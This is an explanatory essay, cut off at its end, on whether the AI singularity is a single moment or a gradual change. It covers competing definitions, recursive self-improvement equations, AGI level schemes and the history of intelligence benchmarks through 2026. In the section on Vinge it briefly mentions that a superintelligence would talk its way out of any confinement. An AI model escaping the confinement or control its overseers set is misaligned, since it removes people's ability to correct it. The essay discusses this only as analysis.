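# The AI singularity as a moment or a gradual change, and the moving standards for machine intelligence

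## What "singularity" and "human-level" have been taken to mean

The technological singularity is a proposed point or period in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which a quantity grows without limit, as 1/x does when x approaches zero. Writers on technology borrowed it in the mid-twentieth century and have since broadened its meaning considerably. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a history of predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), repeats an earlier count of nine overlapping concepts called the singularity.

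People commonly define the singularity as the point at which machine intelligence equals or surpasses human intelligence, though these two events could happen years apart. Most people who use this definition also assume that machine intelligence, once ahead, will grow rapidly beyond ours, and that nobody can foresee beforehand what will follow. The term can therefore mean parity, surpassing, runaway growth or the end of predictability, and the writers who shaped the idea combined these meanings quite differently.

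### The original statements

The earliest use of "singularity" for technological change is second-hand. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) is the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's memoir of his friend, a founder of computing who had died the year before. In it, Ulam paraphrases one conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could not go on in its familiar form. The passage is about technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

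The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion, though he did not speak of a singularity. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Such a machine would have to outdo the best person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century.

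Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence, first in 1983 and then at a symposium sponsored by NASA. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes it as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that von Neumann had apparently meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, since without it the world would get only a glut of technical riches. Human-level machines have a small part in this account, because Vinge reasoned that people who could build a machine equivalent to a human would build a better one soon after. Vinge said it would be surprising if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

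The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the idea famous and changed it again. "The Six Epochs," the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines the singularity as a "future period" of change so rapid that it irreversibly transforms human life. In a set of questions and answers about the book, Kurzweil called machines that match and then far exceed human intelligence "just the precursor" to the singularity. He expected human-level machines by the end of the 2020s and the singularity some fifteen years later, in 2045, when the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing.

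| | Parity | Surpassing | Runaway growth | End of predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, via Ulam | Absent | Absent | Acceleration of technology in general | Human affairs cannot continue in their known form |
| Good | Absent | Far beyond anyone, at everything intellectual | Yes, the "intelligence explosion" | A passing remark |
| Vinge | A brief stage on the way | The essence | Yes, as a consequence | Yes |
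| Kurzweil | A precursor | Yes, by an enormous factor | Exponential, but always finite | Only for people without enhanced brains |

None of the four founding statements places the singularity at the point where machines match human intelligence, but the common definition does, or at least allows it. Much of the disagreement about whether the singularity is a moment stems from this difference.

### Weak and strong singularities

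Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguished a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. A weak singularity can occur without a strong one. It does not require progress to accelerate, since a machine that improves by the same small amount each year will eventually pass a fixed human level.

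The strong kind needs recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Let $A$ be the level of AI, $I$ the fixed level of human intelligence and $k$ a constant. While people do the engineering, the model has AI growing in proportion to its own level and to the intelligence of its engineers:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kIA$$

This is ordinary exponential growth. When $A$ reaches $I$, AI takes over as the engineer, so $A$ replaces $I$ in the equation:

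$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^2, \qquad A(t) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{I} - kt}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the handover. $A$ becomes infinite at $t = 1/(kI)$, when the denominator reaches zero. To illustrate, Kendiukhov used processor performance as a proxy for AI, with a doubling every 18 months, and supposed that humans start 100 times ahead. AI then reaches parity after about ten years, and $A$ becomes infinite a little over two years later. These dates mean little, because processor speed is a poor proxy for intelligence and, as Kendiukhov conceded, the human lead is extremely hard to measure.

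The shape of the curve matters more, and small changes to the equation can alter it. With $A^n$ in place of $A^2$, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if $n$ is greater than 1. At exactly 1, it stays exponential. If the growth rate depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, the curve becomes a double exponential (an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially), which gets extremely steep but is finite at every date. Kurzweil's growth curves are of this last type, and he wrote that from a mathematical perspective "there is no discontinuity, no rupture". By this classification, Kurzweil's forecast, the best-known one, is not a forecast of a strong singularity.

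Physical limits rule out a literal infinity, and Kendiukhov treated it as an idealisation that marks a change of regime. The strong definition does not require a definition of "human-level", because a quantity heading for infinity passes every level anyone might pick. The weak definition needs one, because even someone who knows exactly how fast machines are improving cannot date the crossing without knowing how far away the human level is. Kendiukhov allowed that the two kinds of singularity could arrive in a different order from the one in the model, with the runaway phase starting before parity if AI becomes good at AI development while still behind people in general.

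Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked instead for what the various accounts share. After almost a decade of work with the Sapience Project, a London think tank, Eden identified three components: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. Superintelligence here means intelligence far above the human range, whether in machines or in enhanced people. Applied to AI, the word now usually means a system much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Eden modelled discontinuity on the event horizon of a black hole, the boundary past which an outside observer sees nothing, but allowed the turning point to last anything from a few hours to decades, so even a perfectly smooth curve could qualify.

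One can also accept some of the three components and reject others. Eden gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity because he thinks this step need not be more important than earlier emergences of complex systems. Eden's formula does not include parity.

### Equal to which humans, at what?

The usual term for parity with humans is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's use. Neither use settled how well such a system must perform, or on which tasks. Any claim that a machine is "equal to a human" leaves at least four questions open.

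Definitions of "human-level" differ partly in which humans they use for comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares one definition that requires work as good as a typical human's in most professions with another that requires matching the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. The gap between them is large. The median adult cannot read an X-ray, the median radiologist can, and the best radiologist catches things the median one misses. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed way to combine their abilities, "human-level" is a "sociological comparison" and cannot define anything in theory. That seems right about theory, but people can still choose a comparison group and measure against it, provided they say which group they chose.

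The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 that human-level systems should be able to do the tasks for which humans get paid, which include physical work such as plumbing. OpenAI's charter echoes this standard, according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of the field, had also included physical work when he predicted in 1970 a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observed that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Some definitions still include a physical task. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus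 that requires the first AGI to assemble a model car and pass a two-hour Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person.

Cost is the condition that definitions most often leave out. A system that does an accountant's job at ten times an accountant's salary matches human ability but is too expensive to matter to employers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a separate term, "replacement AI", for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people.

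Another question is whether a single system must do everything. A thousand specialised programs, each better than any person at its own task, might together cover most of what people do, though no one would call any of them general. Burnell and colleagues require breadth in one system. They name ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and think a system that scores below the human median on even one is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks. They would test the system with its built-in tools, and they admit that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

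### Two attempts to fix the level

In its charter, OpenAI uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. The standard is higher than parity with humans, but it applies only to work with economic value, and only to most of that. The systems must work largely on their own, though the plural seems to let a collection of them qualify. The definition leaves open which humans are the comparison, at what price the systems must do the work, and whether physical work counts. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "generally smarter than humans", which drops the economic test. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

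*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a grid that scores depth of performance separately from breadth. The performance scale runs as follows.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None |
| 1, Emerging | On a par with an unskilled person, or slightly above |
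| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reports that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, was a Virtuoso at one task, while the chatbots of about 2024 were general but only Emerging. Competent AGI is probably the level closest to what most people mean by AGI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists among the grid's principles a focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it, and on the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint. Physical ability adds to a system's breadth, but no level requires it.

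In their grid, Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must master to count as general, as Scientific American pointed out. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to classing systems as either narrow or general and proposed five degrees of breadth. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original levels, published a more detailed scheme that compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The 2023 percentiles referred to skilled adults, a group with a different median, so the same laboratory has published two different midpoints for human performance within three years.

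### What "threshold" can mean

Much of the argument over whether the singularity is a moment depends on which of three senses of "moment" is meant. It can mean a sharp change in the process itself, as when water freezes. It can mean a line set by definition at a point where the process doesn't change sharply, such as legal adulthood at eighteen. Or it can mean a vague boundary with clear cases on either side, like the one between day and night. Noon is clearly day and midnight is clearly night, but there is no exact minute during dusk when night begins.

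The 50th percentile of skilled adults is an arbitrary threshold, set by agreement as a legal one is. Once people have agreed on the tasks and the sample, a system crosses it on a particular date, even if its progress that year was no faster than the year before. "As intelligent as a human", with nothing further specified, has no sharp boundary. Kendiukhov's handover from human to machine engineers is a real change of regime, like water freezing, because a different equation governs growth afterwards. It could still look gradual to the people living through it, because the two equations give exactly the same speed when $A$ equals $I$, and the new curve pulls away from the old one only later.

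There are four main positions on where the singularity falls. Some people hold the threshold view, that it is a definite point after which AI development itself behaves differently. Others hold the sliding view, that machines overtake people gradually and unevenly, ability by ability, with no single moment of crossing. A third group holds that machines have already crossed the line, and that people failed to notice or changed the standard. A fourth group denies that there is one line to cross, arguing that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities with no common scale for comparing machines with people.

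## The tests that were meant to show machine intelligence, 1950 to 2026

People in all four camps base their arguments on the same history. Since 1950, researchers have proposed many tasks that supposedly only an intelligent machine could do, and machines have now done almost all of them. The early tests were conversations and games. Most of the later ones are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark stops being useful when it is saturated, meaning that the top systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them.

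### The Turing test

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to pass as the human, and decides which is which. Turing saw this as a very general test because the interrogator can bring up almost any subject. An interrogator who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for calling only the person intelligent. Early critics objected that human judges might be easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a small set of rules. Some users thought it understood them, which seemed to prove the critics right.

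Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, made passing the Turing test feasible. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used an easier version in which each judge talks to a single partner and then says whether that partner is human. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people and 22% for ELIZA.

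A year later, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing's harder three-way game, where the judge compares a person and a machine side by side. They registered their hypotheses beforehand, ran the study with 126 undergraduates, and repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes. The software delayed the machines' replies to imitate reading and typing. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games (69% among the students, 76% on Prolific) and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Both models were told to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and Llama 3.1's to 38%.

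A score near 50% is hard to interpret by itself, because judges who are only guessing will produce it too. To rule that out, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA in the same games. Judges picked it as the human only 23% of the time, so they could find the human when the machine was weak. GPT-4.5 scored above the roughly 50% expected if judges had seen no difference between the two witnesses, so they evidently noticed some difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

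Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. A witness's not knowing something was one of the best clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and intelligence only indirectly. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth called the test "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". ELIZA's 23% gives some support to Seth's view, although many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

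No single test replaced Turing's. Jones and Bergen suggested longer conversations, expert judges and rewards for correct answers. But AI researchers had turned to other measures long before the 2025 pass, which barely made the news, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

### Chess, Go, photographs and exams

Chess was the first of those other measures. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a detailed plan for a chess program in 1950, and for decades people treated good chess as a sign of thought. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It searched about 200 million positions a second and scored them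 with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. Scientific American has since written that chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion". This is an example of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

Go looked harder for machines than chess. Players have far more moves to choose from, and nobody had found a good rule for scoring a position, so Deep Blue's method did not carry over. Strong players often attributed their choices to intuition. DeepMind's AlphaGo studied human games and played against itself to learn which moves looked promising, then concentrated its search on those. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Researchers concluded that a machine could learn a skill nobody knew how to write down. AlphaGo was still as narrow as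 Deep Blue, since it could play only one game. DeepMind went on to work on video games and to build AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone.

A year earlier, in 2015, an image-recognition program had beaten the estimated human error rate of about 5% in the ImageNet competition. In that competition, which began in 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and got five guesses for each. The human estimate came mainly from one researcher, who had practised telling apart the many dog breeds among the categories, so "human-level" here meant level with a single trained person. Vision researchers moved on to harder tasks, such as finding every object in a cluttered scene.

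The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schemas in 2011 to replace the Turing test, because a machine can bluff through small talk but not through a question with one right answer. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Getting both versions right was supposed to require common sense about objects. In a 2016 competition the best program scored 58%, not far above guessing. By 2019 language models were scoring about 90%. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had developed the test with Levesque, later accepted that it had been beaten but did not conclude that machines had acquired common sense. Its successor, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 such problems, filtered to remove sentences in which word statistics gave the answer away.

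Professional exams came next, though they were designed for people. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, which lawyers in the United States must pass to practise. That ranking depended heavily on the comparison group, and the researcher Eric Martínez later calculated that GPT-4 stood at about the 48th percentile among people who passed. A bar exam also tests only a small part of what lawyers do. A person who can answer the questions can usually learn the rest of the job, but there was no reason to assume the same of a language model.

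### ARC-AGI: three tests in seven years

With enough practice or programming, a machine can do well on any one of these tests without being able to learn other skills. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed a benchmark in 2019 to avoid this weakness. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system picks up new skills. In the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should be useless, and solving it takes only basic notions such as objects, shapes and counting.

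Language models made almost no progress on the ARC-AGI benchmark for five years. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up to run the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing it reached 87.5%, at about $4,560 a puzzle, compared with roughly $5 for a person. OpenAI had trained the model on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize accepted that o3, unlike earlier models, could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but declined to call it AGI because it still failed some very easy ones. The foundation wrote that people would know AGI had arrived once nobody could devise tasks that were easy for ordinary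 people and hard for AI.

It was still possible to devise such tasks. In March 2025, ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, which used the same kind of grids but harder rules. Several rules might interact, a rule might change with context, or a shape might stand for something else. The designers also removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying every possibility. Plain language models scored 0%, and publicly available reasoning systems scored below 10%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited how much computing a team could use, scored 24%. Commercial models that were not subject to that limit scored much higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is listed at 89.2% on the leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* as of June 2026.

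The foundation had some doubts about such scores. Its technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the results, until hardly anything on the real test was new. The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. It cites as evidence a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. The run shows that Gemini 3 was trained on ARC data, but not how much of its score came from that.

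ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, dropped the fixed puzzles in favour of small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan a route to it. The score depends on how few actions this takes. If a typical successful human needs $h$ actions to finish a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI's score for the level is

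$$S = \left[\min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)\right]^2$$

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, meaning that people can solve every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished. But OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's public logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, and ARC Prize itself put the average person at 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

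The foundation expected ARC-AGI-3 to stay hard for longer than it did.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, standard setup | 62.7% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra, reasoning preserved | 99.9% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
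| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

ARC Prize does not list the setup next to its November scores. Its entry for GPT-6 matches the run with reasoning preserved, so the later figures probably come from similar runs. Only the leading models have saturated the test. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 and under 6% on ARC-AGI-3.

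### A model or a whole system?

GPT-6 Astra's two September scores come from the same model and differ because of the harness, the software that passes information to the model and controls what it can remember. In the standard setup, Astra loses its private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes it wrote. The other setup uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the reasoning between requests and compress a long history into a summary.

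OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the official harness of the time, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 had to work out the game again at every turn. In July, OpenAI found that when it preserved the reasoning and summarised the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

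Keeping track of earlier work also mattered more for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 than thinking longer about each move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for every level of reasoning effort. With its reasoning preserved and the effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7%, compared with 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard setup.

Both scores depend partly on the software around the model, because a model cannot play without some. The standard setup is also a choice, and a harsh one, since a person in the same position would forget every thought after each move and have to rely on a notepad. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they remembered their thoughts, so preserving a model's reasoning between moves brings it closer to the conditions people played under. However, memory features differ between companies, so when every model runs in its maker's setup, a higher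 score may reflect better software around the model.

A harness can also contain the answer, or much of it. While building the benchmark, ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses and showed them a few of the public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one harness, for which the human designers had supplied the insight, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. This objection does not apply to Astra's result, because OpenAI's memory features contain nothing about the games and Astra scored 99.9% on games that the foundation had kept private.

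The standard score is the right one for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, though the two figures came from different setups. In the same setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain. The 99.9% figure is the better guide to what people can get an AI to do, since any developer can switch on the features behind it. In March, ARC Prize planned to keep harnesses out of its official scores, but since September it has published both figures.

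Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels when its reasoning was preserved and its effort was set to maximum. Before the launch, ARC Prize had guessed that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. Cost still separated them, since the 99.9% run cost about $18,800 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, about twenty times what the foundation paid a human tester.

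ARC Prize called the result a major milestone and repeated its warning from the launch that saturating the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, which most situations in the outside world lack. The foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

### Exams at the edge of human knowledge

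Other designers tried to make tests last by asking questions that hardly anyone could answer. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025, after rejecting questions that leading models could already answer. It has about 2,500 doctorate-level questions across many subjects. The first models to take it scored below 10%. According to Live Science, experts regard doing well on the exam as necessary for AGI but do not consider it a test of AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 57.2% with tools, so there was still room for higher scores in September 2026.

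The research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 as a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take experts weeks. Models can run code while working on a problem, and a program checks their final answers. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records 2% for xAI's Grok 4 that month. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro later raised the record to 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

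The last jump in scores partly reflects a change in the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 others. Flawed problems may therefore have caused some of the earlier failures, and the scores of 38% and 97.6% are not directly comparable. Even so, flawed problems cannot explain most of the rise from 5% to nearly 100%.

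OpenAI's role is another reason for caution, because the company paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checked whether this access gave the model an unfair advantage. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems used for scoring, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. The difference was not statistically significant, but cheating would have produced the opposite pattern.

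Epoch AI already had a harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed and that nobody had solved by August 2026. The model must now produce a full proof or disproof, not just a correct final answer. It has to write this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it has 72 hours and $300 of computing for each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%, and four other models solved none. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five. Since no person had solved any of these problems, even a score of 3% exceeds what people had achieved on them, so the benchmark cannot show when a machine reaches parity with humans.

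### How long the tests lasted

| Test | In use from | Passed or saturated | Time taken | What researchers turned to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | 1950 | 2025 | 75 years | No agreed successor |
| Chess | 1950 | 1997 | 47 years | Go |
| Go | No clear start | 2016 | – | Video games |
| ImageNet | 2010 | 2015 | 5 years | Harder vision tasks |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | 2019 | 8 years | WinoGrande |
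| Bar exam | Designed for people | 2023 | – | Doctoral-level questions |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | December 2024 | 5 years | ARC-AGI-2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not by September 2026 | – | – |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | By June 2026 | At most 15 months | ARC-AGI-3 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 months | FrontierMath Erdős |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 months | Successor in planning |

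The shrinking lifetimes partly reflect faster progress, but machines also had different abilities when each test was set. In 1950 computers could barely play chess, whereas the designers of ARC-AGI-3 had to find something that models already able to write software and solve research problems could not do. Developers also run their models on a new benchmark within days of its release and study the failures, as OpenAI did in July 2026. Nobody did this for the Turing test in the 1950s. The pass marks also differ. Deep Blue had to beat one man over six games, and GPT-4.5 had to fool half of its judges for five minutes, while ARC-AGI-3 required a machine to learn dozens of unfamiliar games about as efficiently as the people who finished them.

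## The case for a threshold

Anyone who holds the threshold view has to explain why AI development would proceed differently after some point. The usual explanation is the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement. Once machines do the research, progress no longer depends on how fast people can think.

### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion has two premises:

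1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.

This machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can also design a machine better than itself, and its successor can do the same. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

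That claim is too strong, because the premises guarantee a next step but don't establish how large it is or how long it takes. An earlier version of the argument, in Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), has the same gap but a lower threshold. In that version, the explosion begins once a machine is "good enough" to design a better one, regardless of its other abilities.

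The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into smaller steps. Chalmers used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
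3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if nothing prevents it, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a decision by people or machines not to continue. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the conclusion could be true even if the whole process took longer than a human lifetime. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the singularity is a moment.

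The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers argued that they will probably use an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't improve the process to get more intelligent children. Copying a brain into a computer has a similar limit, because a more accurate copy is still only as intelligent as the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all look extendible. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) doubted this because learning algorithms often stop improving, however much people adjust them. The record since then favours Chalmers. Developers have kept improving language models, which are built with machine learning, and within months took them from failing the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark to scoring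 near its maximum.

The third premise, the feedback loop, depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's argument is compatible with both steady and shrinking gains. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, machines become a hundred times more intelligent in 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

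Chalmers also showed that the argument does not require a single quantity called intelligence. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. If better programmers write programs that are even better at programming, programming ability explodes, and every ability that depends on it rises too.

### Vinge's wall

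Vinge claimed that people could not predict what would come after the threshold. Humans can try out possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster than animals adapt through natural selection. He thought that much faster minds would create a world as different from ours as ours is from the animals'. He wrote that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations led to things they could not imagine.

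In an online debate about the essay, collected in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor replied that people might predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that affect them without following its thoughts. Lice and ants understand almost nothing about people, yet their crude models of us have been good enough for them to thrive. Vinge himself predicted one such behaviour when he said that a superintelligence would talk its way out of any confinement.

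Some events, such as eclipses, would remain predictable after a singularity, and others, such as next year's share prices, are unpredictable already. The limits of prediction therefore don't fall at any particular date. If there is a definite threshold, it has to come from the way intelligence grows.

### What the equations say

Let $I$ now be the level of machine intelligence and $k$ a constant. The exponent $p$ describes how strongly the machines' intelligence feeds back into their own improvement:

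$$\frac{dI}{dt} = kI^p$$

As in Kendiukhov's model, growth is exponential when $p = 1$, and only a $p$ above 1 leads to infinity at a finite date. When $p = 2$, dividing both sides by $I^2$ and integrating from $I(0) = 1$ gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{I} = kt, \qquad I = \frac{1}{1 - kt}$$

With $k = 0.25$ per year, the first four doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months. At year 4 the denominator reaches zero and $I$ becomes infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds the same sequence in a 1985 model by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In Solomonoff's model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, so every doubling of speed halves the wait for the next.

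When $p$ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. The table gives the year each curve reaches a given level, with the same starting point and $k$.

| Level of $I$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 8 | 14.6 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 24 | 11.1 | 3.75 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 4 |

Suppose that human level is $I = 4$. Machines pass it on all three curves, but only one curve blows up. On that curve, they pass it at year 3, when intelligence is growing at 100% a year. The rate is 99% shortly before and 101% shortly after, and the same equation holds throughout. Nobody could work out the human level from the equation alone. The exponent, or in economic terms the returns to research effort, determines whether growth explodes or slows down.

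### Parity in one job

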